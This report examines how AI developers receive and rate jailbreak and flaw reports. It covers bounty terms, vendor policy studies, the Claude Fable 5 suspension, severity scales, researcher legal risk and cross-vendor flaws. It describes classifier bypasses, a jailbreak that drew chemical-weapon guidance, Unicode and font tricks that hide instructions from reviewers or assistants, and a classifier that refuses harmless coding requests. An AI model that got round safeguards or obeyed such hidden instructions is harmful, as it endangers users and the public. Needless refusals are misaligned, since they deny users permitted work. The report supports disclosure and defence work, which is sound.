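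Anthropic also has a channel for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Fable 5 model. Anthropic launched it alongside a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Its terms are much closer to those of ordinary coordinated disclosure:

| Programme | What it accepts | Reward | Who can take part | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Depends on the flaw | Anyone who meets the rules | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
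| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA; needs Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 channel | Jailbreaks that get hacking help | None | Anyone | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic; no NDA |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety test | $50,000, or less for a partial success | Accepted applicants | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and messages |

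A researcher who doesn't want to join a programme can email a jailbreak to Anthropic, but the company gives one address in its bug bounty policy and a different one on its page of voluntary commitments. Neither page offers a reward for an emailed jailbreak.

Other large developers offer less. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Their programmes cover some other attacks on models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Google accepted prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, while Meta accepted only privacy and security issues, such as training data extraction. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*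 that its usual practice of coordinated disclosure also applies to AI.

xAI sends people with model problems to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Microsoft was one of the first companies to pay people for reporting flaws in a chatbot product. In October 2023 it launched an AI bounty of up to $15,000, which first covered the AI features of its Bing search engine (Microsoft, 2023).

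### What 264 AI vendors accept

The large developers are unusual in having any AI rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample includes app makers and data platforms as well as model developers. They looked for each company's policy on bounty platforms, in the standard files where websites publish security contacts, in search results and on the company's own site.

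Researchers found that 96 of the companies they studied, or 36%, had no channel for reporting flaws. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies, compared with 48% of companies that provide models.

The researchers then split the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 randomly chosen passages, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher coded the rest.

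The policies differed most in which types of flaw they accepted:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
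| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is calculated only from the policies that mention that type of flaw. The 27% for jailbreaks represents three vendors, about 1% of the full sample. The numbers are so small that a few companies changing their rules could reorder the middle rows, but the gap between data access and jailbreaks is too large for a few changes to reverse.

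Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw when it does the kind of damage that security staff already deal with. Piao and colleagues suggest that model extraction is so often in scope because it also threatens the vendor's own property. When vendors explained an exclusion, they most often said that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or was expected behaviour (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility.

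Bug bounties that cover AI flaws don't necessarily pay more for them than for other bugs. Of the 33 with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### Three postures towards AI flaws

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three groups. They call 46 vendors proactive because they tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29, such as Apple, Amazon and NVIDIA, add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, don't treat AI problems as reportable vulnerabilities but offer an unpaid route such as a web form.

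The largest group, 115 vendors, accepts security reports but hasn't updated its policies for AI. These vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

The last group, of 103 vendors, is labelled "restrictive", a misleading name for most of them. Only seven, including the travel site Tripadvisor, explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for any kind of report, and many may be young firms that haven't set one up. The result is much the same for a researcher with a jailbreak, but a start-up without a security contact is easier to persuade than a company that has decided to refuse.

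The study's policy data stop in August 2025, and OpenAI has since changed its position. It had argued that problems with models don't suit bug bounties because they aren't separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly. Its 2026 programmes pay for some prompt injections and for universal biological jailbreaks, but still exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

### How policies compare with incidents and research

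Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving the sampled vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. Papers at four major security conferences had a similar bias to the policies, with more than half covering technical attacks such as poisoning, model extraction and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

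This doesn't prove that vendors have the wrong priorities. The database depends on press reports and public submissions, and a chatbot's racist answer makes a better story than a data leak that a company repaired quietly. A bounty is also a poor way to handle thousands of separate complaints about false statements. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a separate reporting channel, but don't ask them to put all of these problems in scope.

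The delay between research on an attack and vendors explicitly accepting reports of it varied by type of attack. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Asana, a maker of work-management software, invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, about a year after academics showed that hostile strings of text could manipulate a language model's output. Some vendors may have accepted reports of AI flaws under their general security rules before they wrote specific ones.

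### Do the rules suppress findings?

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They argue that the present system keeps important jailbreaks from the people who need to know about them, for three reasons.

Many developers provide no proper channel for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and a form for reporting illegal content. The button gave no acknowledgement, and neither tool had a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which an engineer would need to block it. Contacts inside a developer help only to a limited extent. Gleave knows staff at several developers, and in his experience they listen but dispute the severity of a finding and decide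 for themselves when to update their safeguards.

A researcher in Anthropic's biological programme is bound by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), so she can't publish a jailbreak without the company's agreement, even after Anthropic has fixed it. It is unclear whether she may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some capable people may refuse to take part on these terms. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One commenter who was interested in the field called the NDA "a lot to ask".

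Developers grade the reports themselves, often with unpublished rubrics. A company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and doing so may also save it money.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave show convincingly that a developer could use these rules to bury a finding. Their evidence that this happens often is much weaker, mainly their own experience and comments on a forum. But the NDAs account for some of the missing evidence, so its absence doesn't show that the practice is rare. They also go too far in claiming that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a jailbreak on biological or chemical weapons directly. Anthropic's May 2026 policy invites reports of jailbreaks by email, though Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows that an email address can be of little use.

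Their remedies for individual companies are modest:

- An NDA would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers would publish a grading rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply. An independent expert would hear appeals, and developers would publish statistics on how often they overruled the expert.
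- Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many types of harm.
- Developers would regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with each other.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to take over grading and coordination.

### The case for excluding jailbreaks or keeping them secret

Google has given several reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. Piao and colleagues quote its argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* say that a security vulnerability needs a fix, whereas a risk of abuse often comes with a useful feature, so a company has to limit large-scale misuse without removing the feature. Google also believes that addressing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that an individual report would do little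 to speed up that work.

These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak that produces a rude joke. They are weaker for dangerous subjects, because a biological attack would harm people outside the user's session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs always take so long, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A report can also be useful even if the safeguard remains imperfect. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their bounties to universal jailbreaks on a few subjects, which keeps the number of reports manageable and tests the filters where failure would be worst.

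The case for secrecy is strongest for the dangerous material itself. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the model, and nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once they are public. A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's, so publication isn't always safe even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this, which is why their proposed NDA would still cover prompts and harmful outputs.

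The disagreement is therefore mainly about less dangerous information: that a jailbreak existed, roughly how it worked and how long the developer took to fix it. Publishing these facts after the flaw is fixed would carry much less risk and would show which developers respond quickly. A jailbreak may also work on other developers' models, which is a reason to let the finder warn those developers, and a blanket NDA makes that harder.

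Anthropic's Fable 5 channel shows that a developer can accept jailbreaks on a dangerous subject without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure on Anthropic after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended. There may also be a practical reason to treat biology more strictly, since defenders can often patch the software a hacker would attack but can't patch the human body. That could justify a longer embargo on biological jailbreaks, though hardly a permanent one on every detail.

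### British principles for bypass programmes

In September 2025, two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which gives advice on running programmes for reporting flaws. It examines how far the way software flaws are disclosed can help with AI safeguards, and it calls a jailbreak a "safeguard bypass". Professional Security reported that the two bodies drew partly on the institute's experience of helping to judge a contest on Gray Swan's site in which people attacked AI agents.

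Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three main principles:

- The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it invites outsiders.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique ID for each one and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

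OpenAI's five-question test meets the first principle well. Anthropic's sliding scale is less clear to participants because they can't see the rubric that determines their reward. Google's thumbs-down button fails the third principle, at least for someone who wants to follow up a serious report.

The two bodies also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. A developer without good basic security may fail to act on the reports it receives. The two bodies left some hard questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, and how public a programme should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals partly address these two questions.

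### Legal risks for researchers

Usage policies generally forbid seeking harmful outputs, which testing a jailbreak requires, so a researcher can break a developer's rules before she has found anything. She would most likely lose her account. OpenAI had to stop its own systems from banning the government testers it had invited, but an uninvited researcher gets no such help. Google's generative AI prohibited use policy does make an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

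Computer-misuse law is a less likely but more serious risk. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for biased or dangerous answers, for instance, may not count as security research. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

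US copyright law can also affect researchers, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. It refused one for AI security research in 2024, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on the law and politics of security research. Supporters had until 24 August 2026 to petition for the next round.

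In Britain, a reform of the Computer Misuse Act may help very few people. As drafted in June 2026, its new legal defence covered only British nationals with a particular professional charter, and only when they were scanning systems. *Policy Pulse* cited an estimate that about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals would be covered. Bug bounty hunters would generally be excluded.

A company's safe harbour promise removes some of this risk. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. The promise can also help a researcher who sees private data by accident. HackerOne advises companies to state clearly that good-faith research is authorised, partly because this may help distinguish the research from a data breach under privacy law.

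Each company decides how far its safe harbour promise extends. Anthropic's applies if the company, in its "sole determination", considers that the researcher acted in good faith and followed the policy. Since that policy excludes jailbreaks from the bounty, it is unclear whether someone who reports one by email has the same protection. HackerOne's standard safe harbour for AI research is meant to remove this uncertainty. According to HackerOne, it covers attempts to bypass safety measures and tests of how a model behaves, while a separate statement protects research on conventional systems such as web applications. Companies that adopt the AI version also promise to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work.

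A company's promise not to take legal action against a researcher, known as a safe harbour, binds only that company. A prosecutor can still bring charges, and another country's laws can apply to a researcher who lives there. Many AI products combine one company's app with another's model, and the user may not know whose model it is. A researcher who tests such an app with its maker's permission could still break the model developer's terms, so she may need a safe harbour from both companies.

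## How jailbreak severity is rated, and the Claude Fable 5 case

Developers usually decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is. In June 2026, the US government acted on its own assessment of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model was unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. The government and Anthropic had no common way to describe how dangerous the jailbreak was, and Anthropic then proposed one.

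### From launch to suspension in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

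According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the institute had built a more limited jailbreak, which worked in single exchanges, within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

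Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way to bypass the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the problem with US officials. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, a secondary account, dates Jassy's warning to Thursday 11 June. It also cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request.

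Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

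### What each side claimed

Neither Amazon's report nor the directive appears to be public. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the jailbreak being minor. The government's view comes mainly from short statements and press reports. One such report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" that officials had mentioned.

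| Disputed point | Anthropic's account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who found a jailbreak | Amazon researchers | Researchers at Amazon and several other companies, according to CNAS |
| What it gave the user | Help that weaker public models also provide | Mythos-level capabilities, according to the government's claim as reported by Gold |
| How good the evidence was | Before the suspension, the government gave only "verbal evidence" | The administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner" |
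| Whether Anthropic had a chance to act | The letter didn't specify the government's concern | Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, according to CNAS |

The last point matters most for disclosure and is the hardest to resolve. If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, Anthropic could have started working on a fix before the government intervened. But the model had been public for only three days, less than half of Project Zero's shortest deadline.

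Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the best evidence of how serious Amazon's findings were. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 model.

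This is a specific claim that anyone with Amazon's report could check. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its description of the problem changed. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work, yet it lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that it expects Fable's classifiers to block. The jailbreak may well have added nothing to what attackers could already do, but it did get past a safeguard that was supposed to stop it.

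### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US testing centre, then called CAISI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers were judging the safeguards in general, so their view doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was.

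Anthropic also promised government officials expanded early access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for their own tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is surprising because Trump's executive order of 2 June had kept testing voluntary.

The settlement fits either side's account. Anthropic had good reason to fix even a trivial jailbreak while its best public model was offline, and the government could lift the controls after the fix without admitting it had overreacted.

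### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) soon after the relaunch. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to find its level.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
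|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker public models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of gain | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
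| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that works only for a very patient prompter, but produces attacks no human expert could have written, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain. If the model reports twenty vulnerabilities and only one is real, picking it out takes the expertise that the jailbreak was supposed to supply.

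If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unrepaired flaw.

### Why the date matters for Log4Shell

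Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a very widely used Java logging component. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Two of Anthropic's examples imagine that someone jailbroke a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The attacker would have gained a way into servers around the world before their owners knew about the problem. Both examples are therefore rated more severe than a third, in which a jailbroken present-day model finds the same vulnerability. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

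The same reasoning applies to Amazon's finding. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Fable did, the jailbreak added no capability and would rate CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If the government is right that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level capabilities, it would score at or near the top for capability gain.

### Comparison with CVSS

The obvious model for a jailbreak severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software vulnerabilities. An analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from none to critical.

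CVSS's base score describes the vulnerability itself and isn't supposed to change as attackers' tools improve. Log4Shell scored 10 in 2021 and still does. Users can adjust the score separately for current threats or their own network. CJS has no comparable fixed score, because capability gain always depends on what else is available. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison so that later readers can interpret it.

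A CVSS score also comes with a short code that records the analyst's answers. Someone who disagrees can point to the answer they dispute and recalculate the score. A jailbreak rating is harder to check because publishing the prompt would help attackers, and the model may have changed since the test.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also compares Anthropic's proposal with two other systems used in software security. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, and SSVC is a series of questions that an organisation answers to decide how urgently to act. Software security ended up with separate systems because a severe bug isn't always an urgent one. CJS combines severity and likelihood in one number. Its first two criteria measure what the attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon an attack might follow. A single number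 is simpler to communicate, but two jailbreaks at the same level may need quite different responses.

A scale can also ignore capability gain altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10 that depends mostly on how widely a jailbreak works:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of harmful subjects it works on + 0.3 × average fidelity of the answers)

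In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. Two testers with the same models should get similar results, which is an advantage over CJS. But a jailbreak that gets many models to repeat textbook material could outscore one that gets a single model to produce a new cyberweapon.

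### What a number can settle

A shared scale would have helped in June by giving both sides a question they could test instead of a vague argument about danger. The government and Anthropic could have given Amazon's task to the same set of weaker models and compared the results. This test might have taken days, and the Commerce Department could have asked for it before issuing the directive.

The scale can't determine how much risk the government should accept. Officials might think a medium jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, while Anthropic might think a new classifier is enough. Anthropic has promised a specific response only for the most severe class, where it will begin temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. To avoid another sudden suspension, the government would have to say in advance what it would do at each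 level. Anthropic wants a transparent process, set out in law, for blocking unsafe releases.

### Who assigns the score

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide its own responses, and the draft doesn't provide for an independent arbiter. The rule against lowering a level stops a company from overriding a high total, but not from choosing low scores to begin with. This is easiest to do with capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment.

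CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. One of their four criteria, which Anthropic's draft lacks, would be whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. This criterion is useful because an attacker who can direct an agent for hours may need far less skill than one who gets a single answer.

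Government assessors could judge some threats better than a company can because they would have classified knowledge. But they wouldn't be neutral in a case like Fable's, because the government had already taken a side and had been in a public dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 over military uses of AI. An assessor independent of both the government and Anthropic, with access to the jailbreak and the models used for comparison, would be more credible to each. The independent expert Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for hearing appeals could fill this role if governments, as well as researchers, could appeal.

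### How the baseline moves

It makes sense to compare a jailbreak with existing tools when deciding whether to withdraw one model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing the model mostly inconveniences its legitimate users.

Each new public model raises the baseline for all the others. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its rivals' models look less severe, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. A regulator who saw only the ratings might conclude that the situation was improving. Publishing the capability that a jailbreak unlocks alongside its CJS level would help, because readers could see when the capability was still high despite a lower level.

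A jailbreak gets the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the same technique can look less serious under an NDA than after publication. This fairly describes the immediate risk, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Confidentiality should therefore do little to lower the score of a jailbreak built from public techniques.

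### Why the scale covers only cyber jailbreaks

The dispute that prompted the scale was about hacking, which suits this kind of rating unusually well. An assessor can run a scanner or a weaker model on the same program and see whether it finds the same vulnerability. Assessors have no comparably quick and safe way to test whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, so a biological scale would have to rely more on expert judgement.

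Breadth and discoverability would carry over to biology largely unchanged, but "ease of weaponisation" would have to include laboratory work and materials as well as prompting. Until someone makes these changes, developers will keep rating biological jailbreaks by their own rubrics, even though those jailbreaks could do the most harm.

### The industry version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a jailbreak rating framework. *Explained* (Kumari) describes its aim as a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and lists criteria similar to Anthropic's, including capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

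Rival developers are more likely to use a method they wrote together than one that Anthropic owns, and shared ratings would let a researcher compare how two companies treated the same jailbreak. But the Forum's members make the models that the ratings would cover, and their agreement doesn't bind the Commerce Department, which was the other party to the dispute in June.

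## Flaws that affect several developers at once

A jailbreak that works on one company's model sometimes works on its rivals' models too, but the person who finds it often tells only one developer. The others may then keep offering a vulnerable model without knowing it. Warning all of them is tedious because each has its own form and rules. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Vendors may do little even when warned, as researchers at the University of Cambridge discovered in 2021.

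### Slow responses to shared flaws

Nicholas Boucher and his colleagues at Cambridge found two attacks that exploit the way computers store text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that print nothing, letters from different alphabets that look the same, and control characters that change the direction of writing. An attacker can use these to write text that looks ordinary to a person but that a computer processes differently. One attack, Bad Characters, caused errors in language systems such as translators and filters for toxic comments. The other, Trojan Source, hid instructions in program code, so that a human reviewer would see harmless code while the computer ran something different.

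Before publishing, the team told 19 suppliers of software development tools about Trojan Source and four suppliers of large text models about Bad Characters. Boucher (2024) reports in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that the 99-day disclosure of Trojan Source led to patches for dozens of tools. The text-model suppliers were much slower. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, only Google had acted on Bad Characters when the team gave a talk about the two disclosures in 2022, although Microsoft later began working on a fix.

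The team suggested that data scientists had a different culture from programmers, that large models took longer and cost more to change, and that the press paid less attention to attacks on machine learning. These explanations are all plausible, but a comparison of two different attacks and only four text-model suppliers can't show which mattered most.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) adds that even the vendors who wanted reports preferred different channels, such as a web form, a bounty platform or an encrypted mailing list. The team also found that companies' bug bounties can hinder disclosure to many vendors. The non-disclosure agreements in some AI bounties may have the same effect.

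Responses to more recent flaws have been mixed. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of a conversation with a language model from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 model providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response team. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defences in place, some providers had declined to, and several still hadn't replied after repeated attempts to reach them.

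Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) describes an attack that resembles Bad Characters. A web page uses fonts to show its visitor a malicious command while an AI assistant reads harmless text, so the assistant may tell the visitor that the command is safe. The researchers reported the attack to the major AI platforms, but most rejected the report, usually because they considered it outside the scope of AI model security.

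### The proposal for a coordination centre

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors proposed a system for getting a report to everyone who needs it. Their paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, had contributors from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three main parts:

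- Researchers would use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and say which policies it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it would also include how often the bad answers appear.
- Every developer would run a disclosure programme that accepts safety problems as well as security bugs, lets people report anonymously and offers a safe harbour. An email address alone wouldn't be enough.
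- A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers, data providers, hosting services and government agencies. It would set the embargo for sensitive flaws, hear requests for more time and eventually inform the public.

The centre is the most ambitious part. App makers often build on another company's model without telling the public, so a researcher can't easily work out who needs a warning. The centre could keep better records of which companies use which models, though it would still depend on companies to supply that information.

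The hardest decision for an AI disclosure coordinator would be when to publish. If it waits for the slowest developer, one unresponsive company can keep every developer's users uninformed. If it publishes once most developers have fixed the flaw, attackers can use the details against the rest. Software coordinators face the same choice, but a jailbreak leaves less time to react because anyone who can read the prompt can try it immediately.

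### The audit of 12 reporting systems

Longpre and several of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website where anyone can report flaws in any general-purpose AI system. It provides a standard form and a way to send the report to several recipients.

To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven came from CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE, the bounty platform 0DIN and three public databases of AI failures. The twelfth was a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and had not yet been made into a public form.

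They found five problems and designed a response to each:

| Problem | What the audit found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A page listing 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Rules on scope differ | Some systems take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents, and their categories don't match | All flaws and incidents are in scope |
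| Forms collect different details | OpenAI's security form had 7 fields and MITRE's had 53 | Six required fields, with up to 30 in total |
| Recipients work separately | There was little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | The reporter can send one report to several recipients |
| Illegal material needs special handling | Few forms gave guidance on child sexual abuse material | The site blocks these reports and directs people to the proper authorities |

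The last problem is legal. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime whatever the person's motive, so a researcher could break the law by attaching such images produced by a model to a report as evidence.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but that doesn't show they use it often. Recipients said they urgently needed to know whether a researcher had already published the flaw or was about to, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included this question.

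The team looked at most of these forms between July and September 2025. Details about individual companies have since changed, as OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. The finding that the forms don't match will probably hold for longer, because a new programme at one company usually adds another form.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest included staff of coordination bodies, incident databases and bounty platforms. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

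People who write reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail, so FLARE-AI shows extra questions only when they are relevant and makes most of them optional. The team also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. They also separated harm to an individual from harm to society. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each one but a lot across millions.

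### What a report contains

The six required items are an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The reporter can also add contact details, steps for reproducing the flaw, evidence, plans for publication and a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its records.

Developers told the team that they need more than a model's name to investigate a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. A filter might fail in one of these and work in another.

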